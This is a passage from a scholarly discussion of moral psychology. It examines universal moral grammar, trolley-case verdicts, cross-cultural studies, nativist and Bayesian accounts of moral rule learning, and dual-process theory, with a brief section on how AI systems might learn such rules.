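Jesse Prinz (2008), in *Resisting the Linguistic Analogy*, proposes an emotional explanation of the trolley verdicts. He thinks judging an act wrong is having a negative sentiment towards it, meaning a disposition to feel guilty if one does it and angry if someone else does. People have such a sentiment about intentional killing and a weaker one about failing to help, and the two conflict in a trolley case. The verdict depends on how closely the act resembles a typical killing and how vividly people imagine each side.

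Footbridge is a typical killing, and the thought of physical violence holds people's attention. Switch is not a typical killing, because nobody attacks the man and the agent does not need to intend his death. Prinz admits that Loop is puzzling at first. He suggests that people find it more violent to imagine a man's body stopping a trolley, and that the agent has to intend the man to be crushed. In Man-in-Front the death is a by-product again, so more people permit the act than in Loop. Slightly fewer permit it than in Switch, and Prinz's explanation is that the story draws more attention to the man by introducing him in 20 words instead of 10 and having him crushed between the trolley and the weight.

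This account is flexible enough to fit many patterns, and Prinz calls his explanations tentative, but it does make predictions. If the number of words matters, a longer description of the man in Switch should lower approval, even though his role in the plan stays the same. Making one option more vivid should also change verdicts, but less in psychopaths than in other people. Mikhail's rules predict neither effect.

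Prinz still uses the agent's intention to distinguish Loop from Man-in-Front, so his account doesn't need an unconscious principle of double effect, but it still needs the analysis of means and side effects. Hauser and colleagues go further and argue that something must determine which acts arouse the sentiment, and they call whatever does this the moral faculty. This reply makes their position easier to defend by making it less specific, since a learned association between killing and anger would then count as a moral faculty even though it is not much like a grammar.

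### Where the comparison with language breaks down

Critics doubt that morality has a syntax of its own, as language does. Prinz agrees that people combine agents, intentions and effects in endless ways when they represent actions, but says they also do this outside morality. He notes that psychopaths, who seem to have difficulty understanding moral rules, can recognise that one person is intentionally hurting another. Morality might add only an attitude of disapproval that people attach to the finished representation. Language also has several levels of representation, including sound, sentence structure and meaning, and Prinz sees no similar range in morality.

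The psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob made a related objection in 2007. A grammar connects sounds with meanings in both directions, so a listener can work out a thought from a sentence and a speaker can build a sentence from a thought. A moral judgment goes only one way, from an act to a verdict. Someone who learns only that an act was forbidden cannot work out what the act was. Dupoux and Jacob conclude that morality evaluates things and does not generate them.

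These objections weaken Mikhail's argument from people's ability to judge indefinitely many new acts, but they do not refute it. If the ability to represent actions supplies all the variety, the moral part could be a single unconscious rule, too simple to call a grammar. For example, one prohibition on harmful plans would apply to indefinitely many acts, just as one rule can sort indefinitely many numbers into odd and even.

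Dupoux and Jacob also point out that people process syntax largely without consulting their other beliefs, whereas almost any belief can affect a moral judgment. Someone who learns that a factory's harmless-looking waste is poisonous may change her mind about whether the factory may release it. A defender of UMG can reply that the new fact changes her description of the act but not the rule. A rule against knowingly poisoning people need not include any chemistry, although she may need chemistry to find out whether it applies.

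That reply does not cover every change of mind. Prinz mentions religious conversion and feminist consciousness-raising, after which people may hold different values, not just different beliefs about the facts. Moral rules, if there are any, therefore seem more open to argument than grammatical ones, as Hauser and colleagues allow. But this doesn't show that moral rules never guided anyone. If the boys in Quine's story switched to the other school's grammar, the old one would still have guided them until then.

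### An alarm that checks only the main line

In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene describes a mechanism that could produce the verdicts of double effect without containing the principle. He adopts Mikhail's idea of an act tree and proposes that an automatic alarm checks the tree's main line in chronological order, from the agent's first movement to her goal. The alarm goes off if it reaches an event that harms someone. Greene calls the mechanism myopic because it never checks the branches.

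He gives two reasons why a fast process might have this limit. To check a branch, the mechanism would have to store its place on the main line, follow the branch and then return, which requires more memory than a simple inspection. Side effects are also much harder to represent than means, because a plan contains only the steps the agent needs, while those steps could have endless other effects. Throwing a switch makes a noise, wears the metal and may delay a passenger, who then misses an event. People can still notice side effects through conscious thought, which can also count the lives at stake wherever the deaths appear on the tree.

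In Loop, the inspection begins with throwing the switch and turning the trolley, neither of which harms anyone in itself. It then reaches the collision with the man, which sets off the alarm, and the person feels that the act is wrong even though it would save more lives. In Man-in-Front, the first two steps are the same, but the next event on the main line is the collision with the heavy object, followed by the rescue. The collision with the man is on a branch, so the inspection misses it. With no alarm, the person weighs five lives against one and permits the act.

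Mikhail derives these verdicts from the principle of double effect. Greene's mechanism, however, does not compare means with side effects or treat one as worse than the other. Its verdicts differ between cases because it inspects only part of the plan. One could say that the alarm follows a rule of its own, roughly "object to any plan that contains harm", but this is a different rule, and it is applied only to the part inspected.

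Harm takes many forms, from a shove to a forged prescription, and no single sight or sound is common to all of them. Greene's alarm can respond to harm only if some earlier process has already interpreted the events and arranged them in a plan. His account therefore needs something like Mikhail's conversion rules, but not the deontic rules.

The two accounts predict different results when researchers change the cases. Suppose the man in Loop shouts to the agent to go ahead. Because he consents, hitting him is no longer battery, and his death is still a side effect, so Mikhail's rules permit the act. The harm is still on the main line, so Greene's alarm should still go off. People might consciously decide that consent makes the act acceptable, but they should feel some reluctance.

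The two accounts also make different predictions about the number of lives saved. Under Mikhail's principle of double effect, an agent may not use battery as a means, whether she saves five people or a million. If an alarm competes with a count of lives, more respondents should judge Loop permissible as the number saved rises. Finding such an increase would not decide the matter alone, since Mikhail could add a separate rule for catastrophes, but he would have to state the rule and say when it applies.

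Time pressure offers another test. Suppose an agent can save one man by turning a trolley towards five others, which Mikhail's rules forbid. On Greene's account, the five deaths are on a branch, and people consider them only when they think more slowly. People who have to answer quickly should therefore overlook such deaths more often than deaths on the main line. A 2008 experiment by Greene and other colleagues gives only indirect support. A distracting task slowed people when they approved of harming someone for the greater good, as one would expect if approval needs conscious effort, but it did not change how often they approved.

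Greene's account is also compatible with the uneven verdicts on Loop. If personal force makes the alarm stronger, people should object more to Footbridge than to Loop, as they do. Some people may also treat the rescue as complete once the trolley leaves the main track, and not follow the track round to where it rejoins, so their inspection would stop before it reached the man. But this flexibility weakens the account, because it could explain either verdict on Loop unless researchers find out separately how each person represents the plan.

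### Evidence that a rule guides judgment

The most accessible evidence is generalization to new structures. The program with the rule can classify 2104, which the program with the list of leap years cannot do. Rewording the trolley cases is a weak test because their structure stays the same. A stronger test would use plans that people have never encountered, such as one with a dozen steps in which the harmful means comes near the end. Mikhail's rules give the same verdict however long the plan is. If people judge by resemblance to typical killings, their verdicts should weaken as the case becomes stranger. If they inspect the plan only in a limited way, they might miss a harm that comes late. Memory also limits how well people follow long plans, so researchers would first have to check that participants had understood the story.

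Selective damage can reveal separate mechanisms that normally work together. Deleting 1996 from a list of leap years would cause one wrong answer, whereas changing a number in the leap-year rule would cause many. The moral counterpart would be a patient who can still tell what an agent intends and count lives, but no longer treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. Mallon and Prinz knew of no one who had lost moral judgment alone. Psychopaths, for example, also have weakened emotions in general and may have trouble controlling impulses. Hauser and colleagues answer that researchers had rarely given such people the right tests. Researchers had scored the reasons that patients with frontal damage gave, not their verdicts, and had asked psychopaths to tell moral offences from breaches of convention.

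Koenigs, Hauser and colleagues tested six people with adult-onset damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area that links emotion to decisions. These patients were more willing than healthy people, or people with other brain damage, to endorse acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five people. Their judgments were normal in impersonal and nonmoral cases. In personal cases, they differed only on the difficult ones, on which members of the comparison groups disagreed with one another.

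The result is a problem for the stronger version of Hauser and colleagues' view, which predicts that people without normal emotions will still judge normally. They now allow that emotion may affect the information that reaches the moral faculty in some situations. The pattern is roughly what Greene or Nichols would expect if the damage weakened patients' objection to harm but left them able to count lives. But pushing a man off a bridge combines personal force with harm as a means, so the study does not show which of these the patients had stopped responding to. Testing such patients on Loop and Man-in-Front would be more informative.

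Priming could also provide evidence. People who have just heard a passive sentence are more likely to use a passive themselves, even with different words, which suggests that they represent the structure apart from the content. If people represent harm used as a means in a similar way, judging one such case should make them faster to recognise the same structure in a story about stolen medicine. The order effects on Loop look a little like this, but people may be carrying their disapproval of a push over to the next story. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could precede Loop with an equally objectionable act whose harm is a side effect.

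Direct inspection would be the best evidence, and it is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. A brain scanner measures changes in blood oxygen across regions that contain vast numbers of neurons, and injuries rarely follow the boundaries that a theorist would choose. In a network, researchers can record every unit while it processes Loop and Man-in-Front and look for a pattern that marks the harm as a means. The network might register the difference without using it, so the researchers would also have to change only that pattern. If the network then gave Man-in-Front the same verdict as Loop, the pattern would be helping to produce the verdict. They would still have to find out whether the network takes harm on the branches into account and then excuses it, as Mikhail's rules do, or never takes it into account, like Greene's alarm.

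## Whether the rules are innate, universal or learned

If unconscious rules guide people's moral judgments, people must have acquired those rules somehow. The answer UMG gives is that the rules are largely inborn. But the word "universal" runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. People everywhere draw the same moral distinctions, such as the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.
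2. They draw these distinctions because they all have the same rules.
3. The rules are inborn.

Agreement about cases across societies does not establish that people follow the same rules. Mikhail's principle of double effect separates Loop from Man-in-Front, but so does the alarm that Greene describes in *Moral Tribes*, which responds to harm on the main line of an act tree even when nobody pushes anyone. Two societies could therefore reach the same verdicts in different ways. Even if the rules were universal, they might not be innate. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, points out that most cultures have fire, weapons, clothing and marriage, none of which is likely to be innate. People everywhere face similar problems with similar minds, and often arrive at similar solutions. To argue from universality to innateness, he says, a nativist (someone who thinks morality is inborn) has to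 show that there are moral universals, that no other plausible explanation accounts for them, and that the inborn machinery behind them is specific to morality.

An inborn trait can vary with the environment. Prinz gives the example of the blue-headed wrasse, a fish whose largest female becomes male when the male leader of the harem dies. The fish inherits both possibilities, and its circumstances determine which one develops. Chomsky's linguistic parameters work similarly, and the philosopher Susan Dwyer (2006) extends them to morality. She proposes universal principles with settings that depend on the child's environment. On this view, nativism predicts moral diversity. Differences between societies therefore don't refute nativism, but they limit which principles could be inborn and how much those principles could determine.

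### What people in different countries agree on

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of the first claim, reported in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. They collected answers to Switch, Loop and Footbridge in ten languages. In all 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch (81% when averaged over countries), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%).

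It is unlikely that 42 countries separately arrived at this order through local custom, and Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic cognitive processes. But the order only partly supports Mikhail's model. The model predicts the drop in approval from Switch to Loop, but it doesn't explain the drop from Loop to Footbridge, which is more than twice as large, because it forbids both acts. The study also didn't include Man-in-Front, so it can't show that the means/side-effect distinction lowers approval of Loop. The participants were volunteers on a website, who probably have more in common with one another than their countries' populations do.

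The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. It was lower in countries with low relational mobility, where people have few chances to leave old relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there have more reason to worry about how others see them, and that refusing to sacrifice someone may show that they can be trusted. If so, the general level of approval has a different source from the pattern across cases.

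In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments on personal force in 45 countries across all inhabited continents. They grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Personal force lowered approval in all three. The interaction between personal force and intention, which makes personal force matter more when the harm is a means, appeared clearly in the Western cluster. The evidence for it was inconclusive in the other two because the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

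These results make it harder to treat universality as the sign of a moral rule. Personal force is not part of Mikhail's rules, but the evidence that it is universal is at least as strong as the evidence for the means/side-effect distinction. A defender of UMG could attribute the effect of personal force to a universal performance factor, but such a factor might also explain other shared patterns.

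Country samples of this kind consist mostly of people who use the internet and have been to school. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were traditional communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Participants judged stories about wrongs such as theft and physical harm, committed either on purpose or by accident. People in all ten societies took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but the societies differed greatly in how much weight they gave them and for which wrongs. Intention made a large difference in Los Angeles and a much smaller one among villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

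Mikhail's prohibitions and his principle of double effect both depend on the agent's state of mind. If some societies give little weight to whether a person acted on purpose, they can hardly give much to the finer distinction between means and side effects. A nativist could treat the weight of intention as a parameter, but parameters in Chomsky's sense have a few fixed settings, and Barrett and colleagues found differences of degree. If experience can change a principle's weight almost without limit, little of the principle's content can be innate.

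Together, the three studies support a modest version of the first claim. People in very different places notice some of the same features of an act, but the weight they give those features varies, and some of the features are not in Mikhail's rules.

### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Nativists have a second argument, which does not depend on surveys. Chomsky reasoned that children hear too little language, and too little correction, to work out the grammar they end up knowing, so part of that grammar must be inborn. Mikhail makes the parallel case in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, where "stimulus" means the evidence that reaches the child. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

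1. Children draw complex moral distinctions at an early age.
2. To learn these distinctions from experience, they would need either instruction in the rules or examples that rule out simpler alternatives.
3. They receive neither.
4. So they do not learn the distinctions from experience, and the mind must supply them.

Mikhail concludes that a child has unconscious knowledge that goes "well beyond anything she has been taught", and that there are grounds for thinking this knowledge may be innate. This does not establish that the innate part is specific to morality, which requires a further premise.

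Much of the evidence for the first premise concerns intention. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) distinguish two kinds of innocent mistake. In the first, a girl trips and knocks over a friend's tower, and a child judging her can excuse her simply because she did not mean to do it. In the second, she throws away a friend's drawing because she thinks it is scrap paper. The child must work out that her false belief led to an outcome she did not intend, and that this makes the act less bad. Proft and Rakoczy say that existing studies tend to find that children take intention into account from about three or four years old in the first kind of case, and later in the second.

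Children excuse accidents early, but this does not show that they distinguish means from side effects, because the agent in both Loop and Man-in-Front knows exactly what will happen to the man. To show that children draw this finer distinction, an experimenter has to give them matched stories in which the agent foresees the harm both times. The ages are also consistent with both sides of the dispute. A nativist can say that the rule is innate but children cannot apply it until they learn to reason about beliefs. An opponent can say that children learn the rule once they understand beliefs well enough to notice when adults excuse people.

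Children's understanding of conventions provides another kind of evidence. Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists, whose work Prinz discusses, argue that people in all cultures distinguish moral rules from merely conventional ones. Kicking strangers is morally wrong, for example, while going to the office in pyjamas is only conventionally wrong. One way researchers test for the distinction is to ask whether an act would be all right if someone in authority permitted it. Parents rarely explain to children that some rules depend on authority and others don't, so the distinction seems to be innate.

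Children may also learn which rules are universal from how much people agree about them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose book *Rational Rules* is reviewed at length in May (2023), thinks children use agreement as evidence. A child in Australia may at first believe that July is a winter month everywhere. When people in films call it a summer month, she can reconcile the two by concluding that the answer depends on where one lives. Similarly, if people disagree about whether cousins may marry but agree that stealing is wrong, she has reason to treat the first rule as relative and the second as universal. This seems less convincing for the youngest children, who may never have met anyone who disagreed with their family about table manners. But they could still notice that adults point to the victim's tears when a child kicks someone, and that there is no victim to point to when a child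 breaks a rule about pyjamas.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny disputes the third premise. In *Moral nativism* (2010), he agrees that children develop a grasp of norms very reliably and that the capacity for this is probably an adaptation. But he thinks that adults support moral development by organising the environment in which the next generation learns, and that no persuasive version of the poverty argument applies to morality. For example, an adult who separates two quarrelling children will often say who started it, what the other one meant to do and who should apologise. Few parents comment on their children's syntax in that way. Children also learn of moral cases through stories, games and gossip, and many of these cases come with a judgment.

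Mikhail can repeat that adults do not teach principles they are unaware of, and add that playground disputes are seldom about whether a harm was a means or a side effect. But a child might still infer the distinction from adults' verdicts, and the argument does not establish how many verdicts she would need.

Prinz mainly objects to the further premise that whatever is inborn is moral. He uses incest as an example. Inbreeding is harmful, so natural selection may well have given people a tendency to avoid sex with close relatives. But an animal can have such a tendency without condemning anyone, and people who already avoid something hardly need a rule against it. Prinz cites a survey in which only 44% of the cultures sampled had an explicit taboo on incest within the immediate family. In his view, turning avoidance into a moral rule takes cultural effort, through which people learn to feel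 ashamed of the act and to blame others for it.

He is also unimpressed by the apparent universality of rules against harm. Every society forbids some harm and allows other harm, in war, punishment, initiation or sport. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy traditionally became a man by beheading an innocent person from another village. If the supposed universal is only "do not harm people unless there is an overriding reason", and each culture may decide which reasons are overriding, then the rule is empty. Mikhail's rules partly avoid this objection because they specify the exceptions, namely consent and the four conditions of double effect. But a nativist then has the harder task of showing that those particular exceptions are universal.

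### Learning a narrow rule from a few examples

The poverty argument would be much weaker if someone could show how a child might learn these distinctions from the evidence she gets. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) offers such an account. It treats the child as a Bayesian learner, who starts with several hypotheses about what a rule forbids and shifts her confidence towards those that make the evidence more probable. The account depends mainly on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. It holds that when several hypotheses fit the examples, the learner should favour the one that covers the fewest possibilities.

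May illustrates it with dice. A friend picks one of several dice, each with six to ten sides, and rolls it twelve times without telling you which it is. Every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if the ten-sided one had. Any particular sequence of twelve low numbers is (10/6)¹², or about 459, times as probable with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

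Suppose a child is learning a household rule about toys on the stairs. She considers two hypotheses. The narrow rule forbids putting toys there and covers four kinds of act: dropping them, throwing them, stacking them and leaving them behind after a game. The broad rule forbids letting toys be on the stairs at all. It covers the same four kinds of act and four more, such as stepping over a toy that her brother left. If her parents choose examples at random from the kinds of act the rule covers, each of the four shared kinds has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one.

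| Violations seen, all of them putting toys on the stairs | Probability under the narrow rule | Probability under the broad rule | Odds in favour of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 8 to 1 |

If she thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, after three examples she should be about 89% confident in the narrow one. She infers that stepping over a toy is allowed, without being told, because nobody has objected to it, which would be surprising under the broad rule. One scolding for stepping over her brother's toy would overturn the conclusion, because that example has zero probability under the narrow rule.

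The two hypotheses differ over doing and allowing. According to May, Nichols explains the means/side-effect distinction in the same way. The outcomes someone brings about intentionally are a subset of those she foresees. A pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing it will make the classmate cry. If adults' examples all resemble the first case, a learner should conclude that the rule covers only intended harm. The learner would then condemn the agent in Loop, who intends the man to be hit, but have no rule against what the agent does in Man-in-Front.

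People may need even fewer examples than the table suggests. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that in the 2016 experiments participants needed only one violation to infer that a rule prohibited producing an outcome but not allowing it. In the case of the toys, one example gives odds of only 2 to 1, so the participants probably expected rules of this type already. This expectation could be inborn, but Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn it as an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what rules are usually like. Someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found each bag to be all one colour needs to draw only one blue marble from a new bag to guess that the rest are blue. Similarly, a child who has found that most rules concern what she does will expect the next one to as well. If the expectation is learned, it should weaken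 in people who have just met several rules of the opposite kind, whereas a fixed inborn bias should not.

Learning might also account for the principle of natural liberty, which permits whatever the rules do not forbid. Mikhail and Nichols disagree about where this principle comes from, but they studied it together in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023). Eighty adults read about a farm with four barns where the mice have just two rules. Half learned that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and the other half learned that mice may visit those two. They all then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 5.7 after the prohibitions and 1.9 after the permissions.

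So adults do not always assume natural liberty. When a teacher lists what is allowed, they take everything else to be forbidden, presumably because a helpful teacher who meant to allow all the barns would not have picked out two. The results for 103 children aged four to six were preliminary. After the prohibitions, the older children were more likely than the younger ones to think the green barn was allowed. When the rules were about barns that mice *have to* visit, children and adults drew opposite conclusions about whether the green barn was allowed. These results are not what one would expect if natural liberty were a fixed part of everyone's moral grammar, but they do not prove that it is learned, since clear evidence could override an inborn default.

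### What a learner must already have

The learning account assumes that adults choose their examples from everything the rule forbids, and the odds in the table hold only if they do. If adults instead only react to what the child does, and small children put toys on the stairs far more often than they walk past toys that other people left there, the child would hear mostly about putting toys there even under the broad rule. The lack of other complaints would then be much weaker evidence that the rule is narrow. Nichols points to records of conversations with children, and May reports that adults in these records often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. Those records are consistent both with adults choosing examples from everything the rule forbids and with adults reacting to what the child does.

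Another difficulty is that a rule against intended harm, together with natural liberty, permits any harm that is merely foreseen. It would even allow someone to turn a trolley away from one man and towards five, which Mikhail's principle forbids. The learner therefore needs a further rule about side effects. May similarly notes that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can allow that children learn broader rules when they get evidence for them, but a nativist will want to see this shown for negligence, self-defence or the weighing of harms, which all require comparing what the agent did with what else they could have done. Showing that an ideal learner could acquire one simple contrast does not show that children acquire the whole system this way.

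The deepest limit of the size principle is that it can only select among hypotheses the learner can already form. The child on the stairs could favour the narrow rule only because she could already distinguish putting a toy somewhere from letting it stay there. A learner without the concepts of agent, cause and intention could not consider the rule against intended harm. Learners in other Bayesian accounts also start with a good deal in place. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017), for example, model how people learn to value others' interests. Their learner infers how much weight to give different people, but begins with an abstract method for including other people's welfare in its own decisions.

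This narrows the dispute to whether the rules that operate on representations of actions, causes and intentions are inborn as well. Hauser and colleagues already hold that the systems for forming these representations are not specific to morality, and Nichols's account relies on them too. The poverty of the stimulus argument is weakest for the rules, because a learner who can already represent means and side effects may need only a handful of examples to learn that the difference matters. The cross-cultural findings are also roughly what one would expect if people everywhere could represent intention and learned from those around them how much it counts.

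### Writing the distinctions in or having them learned

Someone building a machine does not have to settle where people got their moral rules. She can write a distinction into the program or let the program learn it from examples. In practice, she needs to know whether the learner can represent the structure of an act.

Suppose a researcher describes each trolley case to a learning program by four features: whether the agent touches the victim, whether he uses a switch, how many people die and how many are saved. Loop and Man-in-Front then have identical descriptions. If 56% of people permit the first and 72% the second, as on the Moral Sense Test, and the training data contain equal numbers of answers to each, the program's best prediction is 64% for both. More examples would only make that figure more precise. If she adds a fifth feature, whether the plan requires the victim to be hit,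 the program can quickly learn to separate the cases. She hasn't specified that this feature matters morally, and training on other data could give it a large weight, a small one or none.

She might instead give the program the stories as text and let it find such features for itself, as language models have to, but it might not find the right ones. If most of the stories in which harm is a means also involve pushing, a program that had learned only to classify pushing as wrong would do well on them but fail on Loop.

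May suggests that the mechanisms Nichols describes could help engineers give AI systems moral competence. May also suggests that if such systems fail to learn moral rules under the conditions children face, this may count against Nichols's account. That inference is risky, since a machine might fail because it lacked the concept of intention, which Nichols assumes children have. A machine's success could also be misleading if it learned from far more examples than any child hears.

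An engineer also has an advantage over a parent because she can choose the evidence. She can include matched pairs like Loop and Man-in-Front, add cases in which a side effect is serious enough to make an act wrong, and label permitted acts as well as forbidden ones, so that the program need not infer permission from the absence of complaints. The choice of examples matters because a learner that favours narrow rules will apply the same reasoning to whom a rule protects. Nichols uses the size principle to explain how people come to accept rules that forbid stealing from members of their own community but not from outsiders. If every theft in the training examples has a victim from one group, a program that reasons this way should conclude that the rule protects only that group.

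## Whether rule-computing intuition undermines the split between intuition and principle

A hybrid design keeps its explicit principles apart from the component that learns quick verdicts. If people's own quick verdicts come from rules, whether inborn or learned, this arrangement may rest on a mistake about the mind. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hybrid designs put principles in a separate, slower component because their designers take human intuition to be unprincipled.
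2. People's fast moral verdicts track what the agent intended and what part each event played in causing the result.
3. A mind can track intention and causal role only by applying rules to structured descriptions of acts.
4. So intuition is principled, and these designs draw the line between intuition and principle in the wrong place.

Premise 1 is true of some designers at most. They can find some support in psychology. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that philosophers who defend strict prohibitions are largely finding reasons for what they already feel. He opens with Kant's admission that it is "not so easy to produce a rational demonstration" that a certain sexual act is wrong, although Kant thought everyone saw immediately that it was. A designer who agrees with Greene may well want her principles to come from outside intuition. But another designer might think that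 intuition is full of rules and still write hers separately because an auditor can read a written rule more easily than one buried in a trained network, and the argument doesn't affect that reason.

The conclusion also uses "principled" in two senses. A verdict can be principled because a rule produced it, or because there are good reasons for it. In the experiments on personal force, people objected more to pushing a man with a pole than to dropping him through a trapdoor. They may have been following a rule, but hardly anyone would defend the principle that using muscular force makes a harm worse. Premises 2 and 3 could show only that rules produce the verdicts. A designer can accept both premises and still write down principles because she distrusts the rules people unconsciously follow.

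### Five contrasts under one heading

The opposition between intuition and principle combines several distinctions. A mental process may be:

- fast or slow;
- automatic, meaning that it runs without effort and is hard to stop, or controlled;
- affective, meaning that it involves feeling, or not;
- rule-governed, or associative, meaning that it depends on what has gone together in the past;
- reportable or not, depending on whether the person can say how she reached the result.

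These distinctions often coincide, but they don't have to. Someone asked to name the ink colour of the word "red", printed in green, reads the word whether she wants to or not, so reading is automatic. Someone who presses a button as soon as a light comes on, because an experimenter asked her to, may respond just as fast, but she is deliberately following an instruction.

| Example | Fast? | Automatic? | Involves feeling? | Follows a rule? | Reportable? |
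|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a made-up noun its plural ending | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Braking at a red light, for an experienced driver | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feeling sick at the smell of a food that once made one ill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Doing long division on paper | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding after an hour's study that a painting looks like a forgery | No | No | Perhaps | Probably not | Partly |

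UMG depends on moral intuition being like the English plural ending, which speakers pronounce as "s" in "cats" and "z" in "dogs". Told that a strange creature is called a "wug", they immediately say "wugs" with a "z", though few could explain that the choice depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the sound before the ending. They might be copying "bugs" and "rugs", but someone who pronounces "Bach" in the German way also follows the rule, adding an "s" when mentioning two Bachs, although hardly any English noun ends in that sound. A process can therefore be fast, automatic and unreportable and still follow a rule, so someone's inability to justify a quick verdict is not evidence that it came from something other than a rule.

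A person may also report a distinction she did not deliberately apply. In the 2006 study by Cushman, Young and Hauser, most people could explain why they had rated a harmful action worse than a harmful omission. Cushman and colleagues wrote in their 2010 review that those who could state this distinction had also relied on it more in their earlier ratings. This suggests that they reasoned consciously, but people who feel a difference strongly may also find it easier to put into words.

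Cushman and Greene's *The Philosopher in the Theater* describes a brain-imaging study that supports the second explanation. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with the deliberate use of abstract rules, was more active when people judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful actions. This activity was greatest in people who condemned the omissions. If people were applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been greatest in those who excused them most. Apparently, people needed effort to treat omissions as seriously as actions, but needed no special rule at the time of judging to reach the milder verdict.

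### The evidence for two processes

Greene's dual-process theory combines several of these contrasts. According to the theory, the thought of harming someone in a "personal" way sets off an automatic emotional alarm, which people can override only by controlled reasoning.

In 2001 Greene and colleagues compared people's brain activity as they judged personal and impersonal dilemmas. They counted a dilemma as personal if one could reasonably expect the action to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or group, and it would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Footbridge is personal by this test, and Switch is impersonal. Cushman and colleagues report that the personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion and social thinking, while the impersonal ones produced more in regions associated with working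 memory and abstract reasoning.

Because that study compared different kinds of dilemma, it could not show how people reach different verdicts on the same one. A second study, in 2004, focused on hard personal dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers in a cellar, and a parent must smother a crying baby or the soldiers will find and kill everyone. People take a long time to decide this case and split fairly evenly. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which also helps people override impulses, was more active when participants approved of harm in such dilemmas than when they rejected it.

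Activity that accompanies a verdict may not help cause it, so the next step was to interfere with the reasoning. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007) had people judge dilemmas of this kind while monitoring a stream of digits on a screen. The extra task slowed people when they approved of the harm but not when they rejected it. Rejections were slightly faster, though that difference could have been due to chance.

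Other researchers manipulated the feelings instead. People who had just watched a comedy sketch were more willing to endorse pushing the man in Footbridge than those who had watched a neutral clip, presumably because good humour offset some of their distress. Most patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion also endorsed pushing him. The dementia damages several parts of the brain, so we cannot attribute their answers to blunted emotion alone.

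These findings are good evidence that automatic and controlled processing differ, and reasonable evidence that feeling matters. They do not show that the automatic process works without rules. A native speaker monitoring digits would presumably still notice at once that "Him loves her" is wrong, and we would not infer that she has no grammar. When people reject a harm as quickly while monitoring digits as they do otherwise, the judgment probably takes little attention, but applying a well-established rule may also take little attention.

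Greene's dual-process theory has held up better than his first account of what triggers the alarm it posits. The 2001 criterion can't explain why more people permit Man-in-Front than Loop, since the agent deflects an existing threat in both. The study's reaction times also seemed to support the theory until McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) accepts that the reanalysis overturned his interpretation of those data, but he treats the dual-process theory and the personal/impersonal distinction as independent claims. That is fair, but the theory still needs an account of what triggers the alarm.

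### Analysis before emotion

Mikhail argues that the general objection, that people have to recognise a violation before they can react to it, applies to each condition in the 2001 criterion. The reader has to foresee an injury, identify who will suffer it, and trace its causes far enough back to tell whether the agent redirected a threat or created one. The reader must therefore appraise the act before feeling the emotion, and Mikhail thinks this appraisal, not the emotion, produces the verdict.

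Mikhail (2011), in *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law*, supports the objection with a legal analysis of the stories in the 2001 study. He finds that 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas describe purposeful battery or intentional homicide, before any defence is considered. Two more describe rape or sexual battery, and the last describes a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas involve battery, and only one of those five involves purposeful battery. The rest cover topics such as fraud, tax evasion, insider trading, theft and vaccination policy. In his view, the researchers compared responses to violent crimes with responses to a "disorderly grab bag" of other matters, so their results did not reveal two patterns of moral judgment.

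This is a serious criticism of the 2001 comparison, but it has less force against the later ones. In the 2004 and 2008 studies, the important contrast was between approving and rejecting harm in the same kind of dilemma, so a difference in legal category cannot explain the results. The fact that a lawyer can classify the stories also doesn't show that the participants did. Sorting the stories by how much they upset readers might produce much the same two groups.

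Even if the appraisal comes before the feeling, the feeling might still determine the verdict. Similarly, a listener has to work out the structure of a joke before she can find it funny, but the analysis alone does not make her laugh.

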